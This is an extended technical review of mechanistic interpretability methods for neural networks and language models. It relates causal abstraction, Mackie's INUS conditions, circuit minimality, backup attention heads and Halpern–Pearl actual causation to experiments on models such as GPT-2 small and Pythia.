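A parasite feature can also look plausible, unlike the rule about women and plural verbs. In Llama 3.1 8B, researchers used the same kind of translation to find a variable for carrying the one in two-digit addition. Pasting the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and swaps like this often worked. But when the researchers removed the variable's two coordinates, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of coordinates left it at 99.1% on average. The variable's coordinates can control the answer, but the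 model adds almost as well without them. Other components might have compensated for the loss, so the ablation does not prove that the model never uses these coordinates.

### Incompatible explanations of the same network

Even without flexible translations, many explanations can pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to search almost all of its possible explanations.

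They first started from algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate variables. They tried only two of the 56 algorithms their search allowed, and found 159 alignments with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. They then started from circuits, and found 85 in the network that could each compute XOR on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

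Larger networks had many more explanations. The median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, and fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce it further.

It is unusually easy to find many different explanations that fit these networks. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise that the researchers added, so a wrong hypothesis has few chances to fail. Language models receive far more varied inputs, but they also have far more components in which to find a match. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that the same network and high-level model can be aligned in several ways.

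Proportionality can't always break a tie between two algorithms that compute the same function. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether only the first is true or only the second is. If the four inputs are equally common, the two intermediate variables together have 1.5 bits of entropy in both algorithms, and they determine the one-bit answer. Both algorithms therefore have a proportionality of 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

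Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would help, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different algorithm. They suggest that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. It still matters for finding out which algorithm the network uses.

### Random networks and broken explanations

A simple check is to apply the same method to a network with random weights, as Geiger and colleagues did in their first paper on DAS. In small random networks, DAS could not raise the IIA above chance on the equality task. When the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input, the IIA rose, because DAS had many more random directions to search. They concluded that DAS can't build entirely new behaviour out of random structure, but their result for large hidden layers, and the later results with non-linear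 translations, show how much that conclusion depends on the size of the search.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) proposes making this check a standard statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A common analysis found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues got a similar result from a randomly initialised BERT, in which several activation patterns correlated significantly with whether film reviews were positive or negative.

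Under their proposal, a finding counts only if it is stronger in the trained network than in randomised copies. They call this "a very low bar", and the test probably would not exclude parasite features. Training gives a language model directions for gender and for verb number, so a translation that joins them may work much better in a trained network than in a random one.

Another way to check a measure is to test whether it rejects explanations known to be wrong. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) assembled ten systems with accepted high-level explanations, including a gas, a predator-prey simulation, a computer processor and a small transformer built to follow a known program. They broke each explanation and tested whether more than 30 measures could distinguish the valid version from the broken one. Measures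 based on prediction, correlation or information did poorly, and causal abstraction measures did best.

IIA was among the weaker causal measures. In six further tests, each with a different subtle flaw, it detected only two. The researchers' own measure, causal abstraction error (CAE), detected all six. It samples interventions and averages the distance D between prediction and result:

CAE = average of D(high-level prediction, translated result in the detailed system)

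Some of these interventions disturb parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. If those parts were correctly omitted, disturbing them should not change the result. Versions of CAE without this check missed two of the six flaws. For most systems, 30 interventions were enough to detect a broken explanation reliably. Rare errors require more. If an explanation is wrong for a fraction p of inputs, the number of interventions needed grows in proportion to 1/p.

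This check supplies part of the missing penalty for omissions. The model of the equality task that includes only the left equality should fail it, because disturbing the activations that carry the right equality would change the answer. In a transformer, however, almost every omitted component has some effect, so CAE will rarely be zero and the researcher must choose a tolerance. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues also say that CAE does not prevent contrived translations from passing, or determine which valid explanation is simplest or at the right level.

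### Prediction beyond the tested inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the triviality theorem but do not think it makes causal abstraction useless. Even from a contrived translation, a researcher can learn how to change the network's answer by changing a meaningful variable, and on Woodward's account that kind of control is a mark of a good explanation. They are inclined to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever the algorithm is an abstraction of it under some translation. In their view, a good abstraction differs from a trivial one in how well it predicts untested behaviour.

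Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child does this by comparing the two items in each pair and then comparing the results, they should also succeed with arrows, as long as they can tell up from down. A translation that only matches the algorithm's answers for shapes and faces gives no reason to expect success with arrows. They also cite evidence that variables located with linear translations help predict how language models behave on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

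A result from Sutter, Minder and colleagues supports this reply. Their non-linear translations for indirect object identification worked on new sentences with familiar names, but had a low IIA when the names were absent from training. The translations had apparently learned something about particular names instead of a general way to find the sentence pattern.

New inputs can also reveal that an abstraction names the wrong cause. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* considers a model with two inputs that are always equal, only one of which affects the output. An abstraction that treats the other input as the cause can pass every test on those inputs, but it makes a wrong prediction when the two differ. One commenter on the post suggests stating that the explanation holds only when the inputs are equal. The author replies that this would make the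 predictions correct without making the explanation a good account of the mechanism.

Generalisation is stronger evidence when the new inputs differ more from the training inputs. The parasite feature for carrying the one worked on held-out additions of the same kind as those in training, so the researchers had to examine the geometry of the two directions and ablate them to expose it. A stronger test would use inputs that differ in a way that should not matter if the proposed algorithm is correct, such as new names or currencies.

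Generalisation also does not determine how much detail an explanation should have. If the adding network handles larger numbers in the same way, the model that tracks the partial sum and the model that tracks only odd and even will both keep making correct predictions. The partial-sum model explains the total better, but the odd-even model is enough for someone asking only why the answer was even.

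## INUS conditions and minimal sufficient circuits

Producing an answer may require two attention heads together, or either one may work equally well on its own. A single score for each head can hide this difference. INUS conditions capture it because they describe how causes combine.

### Mackie's short circuit

*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) starts with a house fire that experts blame on an electrical short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It was not sufficient either, since the fire also required flammable material nearby and the absence of a sprinkler in the right place. These three conditions were sufficient together, but the other two would not have been sufficient without the short circuit. The short circuit is therefore an INUS condition, an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary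 but sufficient condition.

In symbols, A is an INUS condition of P if, for some X and Y,

P occurs if and only if (A and X) or Y

and neither A nor X is sufficient for P on its own. For the fire, X is the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler, while Y covers every other way in which the fire could have started. A sufficient condition with no redundant parts is a minimal sufficient condition.

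Saying that A caused P on a particular occasion usually means more than that A is an INUS condition of P. It also means that A was present together with X, the other factors A needs to be sufficient for P, and that every sufficient condition that does not include A was absent. Suppose lightning strikes a barn full of straw just as a tramp throws a lit cigarette into it. Neither the lightning nor the cigarette meets the last requirement, and Mackie thinks people would hesitate to call either the cause.

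Investigators can identify an INUS condition without knowing everything in X and Y. They compare two cases whose only relevant difference is whether A is present. If P occurs only in the case with A, then A is at least an INUS condition of P. "At least" covers the possibilities that A is sufficient by itself or that there is no other way to produce P. This reasoning assumes that some combination of the candidate factors is both necessary and sufficient for P.

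Activation patching comes close to this ideal comparison because an experimenter can run the same model on the same prompt and change one component. The method also works for groups of factors. In Mackie's example, people can discover that wine causes intoxication and only later trace the effect to the alcohol. Similarly, an experimenter can ablate a whole layer, then its heads, then single directions within a head. But the inference works in only one direction, because a head whose ablation changes nothing may still be an INUS condition whose contribution another head can replace.

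### The causal field

INUS conditions depend on what the investigator holds fixed, which Mackie calls the causal field. If somebody asks why a man developed skin cancer this year and not earlier, the field is his life, and a dose of radiation may be the cause. If they ask why he developed it when other people exposed to the same radiation did not, the field is everyone who was exposed. The radiation is then part of the field and can't be the answer, because it is present in every case.

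For a transformer, the field includes the weights, the kind of prompt, and any components that the experimenter never considers removing. A researcher who searches only among attention heads puts the MLP blocks in the field. The values that replace ablated activations also matter, since a circuit may be sufficient when all other activations are set to their averages but not when they are set to zero.

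Which conditions are selected as causes depends mostly on the choice of field. RNA polymerase belongs to every sufficient condition for making an RNA molecule, so an INUS analysis that includes it gives at least as much reason to call it a cause as to call the DNA one. Mackie even considers it arbitrary to call one part of a minimal sufficient condition the main cause and another part secondary. But if the question is why two RNA molecules from the same cell differ, the polymerase is part of the field and is not counted as a cause. Waters reaches a similar result by appealing to actual variation, but somebody still has to choose the population, which raises the same difficulty as choosing the field.

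### Redundant alternatives

Mackie's definition also admits some factors that are not causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) describes a case in which factory hooters sound in Manchester at five o'clock and workers in London go home a moment later. A fault could also set off the Manchester hooters at other times. If they sound without a fault, it must be five o'clock, so the London workers will go home if conditions in London are normal. The sounding of the hooters, the lack of a fault and normal conditions in London are therefore jointly sufficient for the workers to go home, and none of them is redundant. This makes the sounding of the Manchester hooters an INUS condition of the London workers going home, even though it does not cause them to.

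Graßhoff and May responded in 2001 by removing redundant alternatives from the list as well as redundant parts from each alternative. The list for London already includes the alternative that it is five o'clock under normal conditions. That alternative holds whenever the combination involving the Manchester hooters occurs, so they can remove the hooters combination and still account for every time the workers go home.

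Michael Baumgartner added that a cause must stay non-redundant when the analysis expands to include more factors. In *Regularity Theories Reassessed*, he argues that most objections to regularity theories since Mackie apply only to very simplified versions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andreas and Günther argued in 2024 that Baumgartner's theory can either define causation without presupposing it or handle the standard test cases, but not both. They accept that an earlier theory of their own has the same problem.

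Interpretability researchers don't have to infer causation from regularities, because they can intervene. Two heads may be active on exactly the same prompts because both read from the same earlier head, and ablating each one can show whether only one affects the output. Requiring non-redundancy is still useful, since researchers must then justify every component in a circuit.

### Two heads that single tests miss

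Suppose a model writes a name exactly when

(A and G) or (B and G)

where A and B are heads that each carry the name, and G is a component that signals that the prompt asks for a name. Each of the three can be on or off. The minimal sufficient sets are {A, G} and {B, G}. G is necessary because it belongs to both sets. A and B are INUS conditions, since each is a non-redundant part of one set and the model can do without either. On Mackie's definition, G also counts as an INUS condition. The yellow fever virus is similar, because it is part of every sufficient condition for the disease but does not infect people who are immune.

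An experimenter can test the components one at a time, either by ablating each when everything is on or by restoring each when everything is off:

| Test | A | B | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate it with everything on | No change | No change | The name disappears |
| Restore it with everything off | No change | No change | No change |

Ablating one component at a time reveals the effect of G but not of A or B, because either can replace the other. Restoring one component at a time has no effect, because the circuit needs both G and at least one of A and B. An experimenter who relied on these two tests would wrongly conclude that A and B, the heads carrying the name, don't help write it.

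A makes a difference only when G is on and B is off. If the experimenter sets all three at random, independently and with equal probabilities, A has about 0.05 bits of control over whether the name appears, and G has about 0.55. Ablating A and B together would also reveal their role. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, few enough to test, but if three interchangeable heads carried the name, the experimenter would have to test 487,344 groups of three.

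Simply observing the model may not help either. If A and B are on for exactly the same prompts, the data fit equally well with only A mattering or only B mattering. An experimenter has to turn one of them off to make them differ.

Chang and Bergen (2025) point out in *Bigram Subnetworks* that a whole circuit is necessary but not sufficient if it performs one step that nothing else can perform, and that if two circuits can each do the whole job, each is sufficient but neither is necessary.

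### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) work out which kinds of combination each test can detect in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They treat the connections into a component as inputs to one of three logic gates. An AND gate responds only if all its inputs are present, an OR gate responds fully if at least one is present, and an ADDER gate sums its inputs.

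They compare two kinds of intervention. Noising starts with an ordinary run of the model and replaces activations with those from a corrupted prompt. Denoising starts with the corrupted run and restores the original activations. If the experimenter changes one input at a time and the gate feeds directly into the output, the results are:

| Gate with two inputs | Found by noising | Found by denoising |
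|---|---|---|
| AND | Both | Neither |
| OR | Neither | Both |
| ADDER | Both | Both |

Corrupting either input of an AND gate stops it from responding, but restoring one input has no effect while the other is still corrupted. An OR gate keeps responding when only one input is corrupted, and if both are corrupted, restoring either one makes it respond again. An ADDER gate's response changes whenever one input is corrupted or restored, because each input contributes regardless of the other.

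Most methods for finding circuits use noising, so OR gates are the main problem. The result also depends on how the method searches. ACDC removes connections one after another and keeps each removal that makes little difference. At an OR gate it removes one input, which makes the other indispensable, so it finds one of the two. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of each connection with all the others in place, so it finds neither input. EdgePruning learns which connections to keep while limiting their number, so it keeps one input and drops the other.

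Chen and colleagues confirmed these predictions in a one-layer transformer with two heads that each output 1. With s as the sum of the two outputs, a final unit computed one of three functions:

AND: max(0, s − 1)

OR: 1 − max(0, 1 − s)

ADDER: max(0, s), with the second head's output raised to 1.5

They then proposed using noising and denoising together. A connection counts as an input to an AND gate if only noising finds it, to an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and to an ADDER gate if both find it.

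They tested the combined method on GPT-2 small with three tasks: indirect object identification, choosing a later year to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", and choosing "themselves" after "Many girls insulted". For circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections, removing a circuit found by the combined method damaged performance more than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising. The difference was greatest for EAP, as the analysis predicts.

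The combined method also gave more consistent results. Chen and colleagues ran each search 30 times with different random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For circuits of 5,000 connections on indirect object identification, noising with EdgePruning produced about 510 more disagreements per pair than the combined method. The difference was 127 for ACDC and about 15 for EAP. This fits the idea that which input of an OR gate a search keeps often depends on chance.

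The gates were also consistent with earlier findings about what the heads do. Connections into the same OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same function, whereas AND gates combined different functions. For example, one AND gate fed an induction head, which needed input from both a head that detects repeated tokens and one that attends to the previous token. ADDER gates contributed most to the output.

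However, circuits found by the combined method reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as circuits found by noising alone, except with EAP, where the combined method did clearly better. Chen and colleagues accept that this makes it hard to show a practical advantage. A circuit needs only one input from each OR gate to work by itself, so finding the other input doesn't make it work better, but that input matters to an engineer who wants to switch the behaviour off.

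The gate labels are less well supported than the improvement in completeness. If noising keeps more connections than denoising, some inputs to ADDER gates look like inputs to AND gates, and if it keeps fewer, false OR gates appear. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping the same number of connections in both circuits, but equal numbers don't guarantee correct labels. They also checked the labels by removing one or two connections at a time. Removing one connection labelled OR had little effect, but noising had already left those connections out of its circuit, so this result largely followed from how the label was assigned.

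The combined method can also fail when gates are nested, as in the example with A, B and G. A and B feed an OR gate whose result feeds an AND gate with G. Tests of one component at a time find only G, even when the experimenter uses both noising and denoising. A greedy search, which keeps earlier changes as it goes, gives results that depend on the order:

| Order of testing | Noising keeps | Denoising keeps |
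|---|---|---|
| A, B, G | {B, G} | {G} |
| G, A, B | {B, G} | {A, B} |

The order A, B, G misses A completely. The order G, A, B finds all three, but B is labeled ADDER because it appears in both results, even though it has the same role as A.

### Four grades of minimality

Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour, but Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimality. They call a circuit faithful if it matches the full network on the researcher's chosen test. In Mackie's terms, a faithful circuit is a sufficient condition relative to a causal field.

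Their example is a network with two yes/no inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. The component v₁ copies x₂, while v₂ and v₃ copy x₁. The components v₄ and v₅ are on only when the inputs differ, and v₆ is always off. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components are on. Since v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, the output always equals x₂.

| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example | Nearest idea in Mackie |
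|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | v₁ to v₅ | A sufficient condition with at least one non-redundant part |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | A sufficient condition in which each part is non-redundant, given the rest |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ | A minimal sufficient condition |
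| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ | The shortest minimal sufficient condition |

The circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃ shows why local minimality can mislead. Because v₂ and v₃ cancel each other, removing only one of them breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves v₁, which works perfectly.

Adding a factor to a sufficient condition in Mackie's sense leaves it sufficient. If a sprinkler would stop the fire, the original condition has to include the absence of a sprinkler. Circuit tests work differently because they disable everything outside the circuit. Calling v₁ a faithful circuit means that it is enough when the other five components are off. Adding v₂ to the circuit switches v₂ on, which can spoil the result as a sprinkler would.

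Hadad and colleagues call a test of faithfulness monotonic if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. With a monotonic test, a greedy search that tries to remove each component once always ends with a subset-minimal circuit. Every member of such a circuit is at least an INUS condition. If the test is not monotonic, the same search can stop at a circuit that contains redundant groups of components.

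Ordinary tests on language models are not monotonic. For example, accuracy rose when Xu ablated five heads in Pythia 1B, so restoring those heads lowers it. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván found similar oddities in the standard formal criteria for faithful, complete and minimal circuits. Some circuits meet all three criteria even though smaller circuits also do, and some incomplete circuits become complete when components are removed.

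Even cardinal minimality does not guarantee a unique or complete explanation. In the example with A, B and G, {A, G} and {B, G} are both as small as possible. A researcher who reports only {A, G} has found a sufficient circuit but has left out B, which could produce the same behaviour with G.

### Certified circuits

Researchers normally test faithfulness on a sample of inputs, so a circuit that passes may fail on an input only slightly different from those tested. Hadad and colleagues instead use a verifier, a program that can prove a network's output stays within given limits for every input in a region. They join the full network and the candidate circuit into one larger network, then use the verifier to try to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance in that region.

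They applied this method to small image classifiers. The circuits consisted of individual neurons for MNIST and of convolutional filters, which detect local patterns in an image, for the other three datasets. The table's last column shows what share of the circuits found by ordinary sampling remained faithful throughout the region around the test images.

| Images | Average size of certified circuit | Average time to find it, minutes | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region, % |
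|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 19.2 filters | 49.5 | 46.5 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 15.8 neurons | 10.2 | 19.2 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 29.6 filters | 16.5 | 27.6 |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 6.8 filters | 3.0 | 9.5 |

Ordinary sampling took less than a second and found slightly smaller circuits, but most of them failed somewhere in the region. The certified circuits held throughout the region by construction.

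In a second experiment, Hadad and colleagues required each circuit to stay faithful for every set of values that the components outside it could take on images in a chosen region. The certified circuits averaged 5.4 to 65.6 units, depending on the dataset, and took 3 to 90 minutes to find. Of the circuits found by setting the other components to zero or to their average, only 33 to 63% stayed faithful for all of these values.

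Hadad and colleagues prove that, if a circuit has to pass both kinds of test, faithfulness is monotonic under two conditions. The range of images used to set the outside components must include the range of images given to the circuit, and any mixture of permitted values for different components must also be permitted. The circuit then has to work for every permitted setting of the outside components, so returning one of them to its normal value cannot break it.

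The requirement about mixtures is demanding. Grant and colleagues had shown that patching can produce unnatural combinations of activations unless the natural activations form a box, and the proof requires essentially that shape. For most networks, a researcher would therefore have to require the circuit to work with combinations that no input produces. The circuit may then include a component that it needs only for states that never occur.

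With a monotonic test, researchers can also find a circuit by looking for sets of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one member. Hadad and colleagues call these blocking sets. In the example with A, B and G, the smallest blocking sets are {G} and {A, B}, because disabling either set stops the behaviour. The smallest sets that include a member of each are {A, G} and {B, G}, which are the minimal sufficient sets.

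Finding only some of the blocking sets still gives a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three components. In some runs, a greedy search found a circuit whose size equaled the resulting lower limit, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit exists. They acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models, and none of the networks they certified was a language model.

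### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

The attention heads of GPT-2 small can form about 2 × 10⁴³ groups, which makes testing every group impossible. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied whether a clever method can avoid such exhaustive testing in multilayer perceptrons, which are networks of simple units, like a transformer's MLP blocks.

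Many of the searches researchers would like to perform are provably intractable, including finding the smallest circuit that is sufficient for an output and the smallest set of units whose ablation or patching changes the output. These problems are at least as hard as any in the class NP, which includes many that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. Many of these searches remain hard even when various features of the network or circuit are small, and accepting an approximate answer often doesn't help.

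These results concern the worst case. Unless P equals NP, no fast method works for every network, but a particular trained network may be much easier to search. The results explain why ACDC and similar methods rely on heuristics, and why a researcher cannot assume that the circuit a search returns is the smallest.

Adolfi and colleagues also identify some questions that remain feasible, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit. A researcher can do this by removing components in a fixed order. The full network works and the empty one does not, so some removal in that order breaks the circuit. Binary search finds such a removal in at most 16 checks for all 36,864 neurons of GPT-2 small. Removing neurons one at a time would take 36,864 checks, and repeating this until every remaining neuron is indispensable could take about 680 million.

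The component found in this way is at least an INUS condition, because the circuit works with it and fails without it. In the example with A, B and G, the search finds B in the order A, B, G, finds A in the order B, A, G, and finds G in the other four orders. Repeating the search in random orders would therefore eventually find all three components, although a component with many interchangeable copies could take a long time to appear.

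An experimenter can also ablate every combination of heads in a small set and check whether the behaviour survives each time. Ten suspected heads require 1,024 runs. The pair {A, B} requires four, which show that the behaviour survives losing either head but not both. The experimenter still needs some reason to suspect those heads, such as similar attention patterns.

For larger models, researchers accept circuits without proofs of minimality. Chang and Bergen searched for parts of language models that predict the next token from the current token alone, in models with up to about a billion parameters. They trained a mask to select individual weights, with a penalty for keeping more of them. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings produced errors that correlated at 0.959 with those of a table of token pairs. Removing such subnetworks severely damaged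 the models' predictions, which is evidence that the subnetworks are important as well as sufficient for a simple kind of prediction. It does not rule out a smaller subnetwork that works equally well.

### Graded activations

INUS conditions are either present or absent, whereas activations and logits come in degrees. Suppose three heads shift the logit difference towards "Paris" by 3, 2 and 2, and the rest of the model gives "Rome" a lead. The model writes "Paris" only if the heads' total exceeds that lead.

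| Lead that the heads must exceed | Minimal sufficient sets | Role of the heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each head alone | Any one is enough |
| 3.5 | Any two heads | All three are INUS conditions, and none is necessary |
| 4.5 | The strong head with either weak one | The strong head is necessary |
| 6 | All three heads | Every head is necessary |

The heads contribute the same amounts in every row, but their logical roles change with the threshold. At a threshold of 4.5, they have the same structure as the example with A, B and G, with the strong head as G. Ablating one weak head leaves the answer unchanged but lowers the lead of "Paris" by 2 logits, so an experimenter who records logits instead of answers would find both weak heads immediately.

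Recording logits does not solve the problem for a true OR gate, in which a later component responds as strongly to one head as to two, because ablating either head alone still leaves the logits unchanged. In a transformer, heads that act through later components can form AND and OR gates, whereas heads that write directly to the final vector add their contributions, apart from the final rescaling.

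Mackie recognises that some causes vary in size and treats their relation to the effect as functional dependence. The total cause consists of all the factors on which the size of the effect depends, and it corresponds to a necessary and sufficient condition. Each factor is a partial cause and corresponds to an INUS condition. Mackie regards presence and absence as a limiting case of functional dependence.

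The broader relation fits transformers better, but it is much less selective. Nearly every component changes the logits slightly and is therefore a partial cause. To get a short list of causes, a researcher has to choose how much of a difference counts. Hadad and colleagues set a tolerance, and Chang and Bergen set a minimum correlation. A stricter standard will usually make the sufficient circuit larger, so a claim that a circuit is minimal is incomplete without the standard the circuit had to meet.

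Treating a head as on or off also leaves out its range of influence. An experimenter may find that the head carrying "Anna" is an INUS condition for the model writing "Anna" without learning whether the same head could also make the model write "Carla" or "David".

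## Backup components and actual causation

INUS conditions show which combinations of causes would be enough for an effect, but not which cause produced it on a particular occasion. If either of two heads could make a model write a name, both can be INUS conditions even when only one of them supplied the name on a given prompt.

In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment, and either would have shattered the bottle alone, the shattering is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was, Suzy's throw preempts Billy's. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) defines preemption as a case where two routes might each have been sufficient, but only one operates because something prevents the other from operating.

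In both stories the bottle shatters if Suzy, Billy or both throw, so the minimal sufficient conditions are the same. Mackie also requires that, for something to be a cause on a particular occasion, every other sufficient condition be absent. This does not help, because Billy threw too, so Suzy's throw would not count as the cause even when only her rock hit.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known example in a transformer comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which describes a circuit in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (IOI). Name mover heads copy the right name to the output. Backup name mover heads normally do not, but they take over if an experimenter knocks out the regular ones. The original analysis identified three regular name movers and eight backups.

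*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the takeover in more detail. It recorded the margin, which is the right name's logit minus the other name's, and how much each group of heads directly contributed to it.

| Direct contribution to the margin | Intact model | Without the three name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
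| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Margin of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

Removing the name movers takes away 2.52 logits of direct support, but the margin falls by only 0.28. The documented backups offset 1.11 logits of the loss and the other heads offset 1.17, so the backups account for only about half of the heads' compensation. As a group, the other heads opposed the right name in the intact model and supported it after the removal. The heads' contributions do not add up to the margin because other parts of the model also contribute.

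Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of individual components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. In their example, q is 1 when the first heads are present and 0 when they are gone, b is the backup's activation, and w is a push towards the right answer:

output = everything else + [q + (1 − q)b] w

The output depends on b only when q is 0, so when q is 1, ablating the backup leaves the output unchanged. The gradient with respect to b is then zero, as it would be for an irrelevant component.

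They therefore look for heads whose importance grows once the known heads are gone:

growth = effect of ablating a head after removing the name movers − effect of ablating it in the intact model

This score ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that attributed effects in the intact model. Removing other groups of three heads instead, with similar damage, lowered the figure to about 40%, which is worse than chance. The score therefore depends on removing the right heads. Even then, its top eight candidates included only four of the eight documented backups.

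### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent backup components are already active in the intact model, rather than becoming active only when another component fails. They call these components counterweights because the support they give falls as another component's signal grows. Ablating that other component therefore increases their support.

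They tested this on four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these core neurons to a range of doses λ, where 1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation for the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each later direction r contributed to the verdict, and fitted a straight line:

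contribution of r = own contribution + γλ

A negative slope γ marks a counterweight, and a positive one marks a relay that passes the signal on. Of the 81 directions tested, 52 were counterweights, 16 were relays, and 13 had no reliable slope. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well. In the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

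An experiment by Gong and colleagues fits this account. When they reduced the name movers' output in four equal steps, the size of the backups' output rose by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0% relative to the intact model, whereas a switch would have produced a jump. However, both groups of researchers averaged over many prompts, which could hide sudden switches that happen at different doses on different prompts.

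Self-repair may also involve several processes. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. The backup heads' response grew, while the heads that suppress copying lost almost all their strength. Removing the retrieval heads' direct contribution from the inputs of selected later heads did not reproduce the backup response, which suggests the backups also depend on less direct routes.

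If Ahmad and colleagues are right, a backup head is a poor match for Billy's rock, which has no effect on the bottle. A counterweight affects the output throughout, and the first head changes the direction or size of that effect. Their experiments covered one main task and mostly directions obviously related to truth or falsity, so they do not show that all self-repair works this way.

### Causes that ablation misses

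Most circuit searches test whether the output would have been different without a component. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that such counterfactual tests systematically miss redundant causes, just as single ablations missed A and B in the earlier example with G. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives a similar warning. Mueller adds that the tests can miss causes even without a strict OR gate, if either of two neurons alone can raise a later neuron almost to its maximum, so that the other adds little.

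Preemption is easier to uncover than overdetermination. A researcher who has found the first head can ablate it and search again. With overdetermination, the first search finds neither cause, so the researcher has nothing to ablate before searching again.

Mueller argues that models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. If so, a researcher who accepts a few missed causes in return for a faster search would keep missing the same kinds. Because activations are continuous, even a redundant component might have a small measurable effect, but researchers usually discard components whose effects fall below a threshold, so they can still miss it.

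Mueller recommends activating components that are off as well as ablating those that are on, much like combining denoising with noising. This can still miss a head whose partner is also off, so it helps to test groups of components, with a greedy search if there are too many groups to test them all, and to use more varied prompts and output measures, as Mueller also advises. Researchers could develop these methods on toy models with overdetermination and preemption built in.

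A related recommendation is to keep some components that affect other components but have little effect on the output. Mueller uses the example of a hiker who ducks to avoid a boulder and survives. Ducking saved the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. A search that keeps only what survival depends on would leave out the boulder and so fail to explain why the hiker ducked. In Pythia 70M, Mueller searched for the causes of a feature that helps to continue number sequences, instead of the causes of the output, and found features for particular numbers that feed into features for lists of numbers, which an earlier circuit had left out.

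In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model and expected most parallel causes to have additive effects. Chen and colleagues have since labelled connections in GPT-2 small as inputs to OR gates. These are good candidates for simultaneous overdetermination, but their method can mislabel connections.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation that handles Suzy and Billy. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simpler version. X=x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

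1. X=x and the outcome both happened.
2. For some set W of other variables, holding W at its actual values and changing X would prevent the outcome.
3. No smaller part of X=x meets the first two conditions.

The third condition is needed because X can combine several variables. Chockler and Halpern (2024) point out in *Explaining Image Classifiers* that if W is empty, the second condition is the ordinary test of whether the outcome would have happened without the cause.

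When Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's rock does not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is an actual cause. No fact we could hold fixed in this way makes the outcome depend on Billy's throw, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whatever Billy does.

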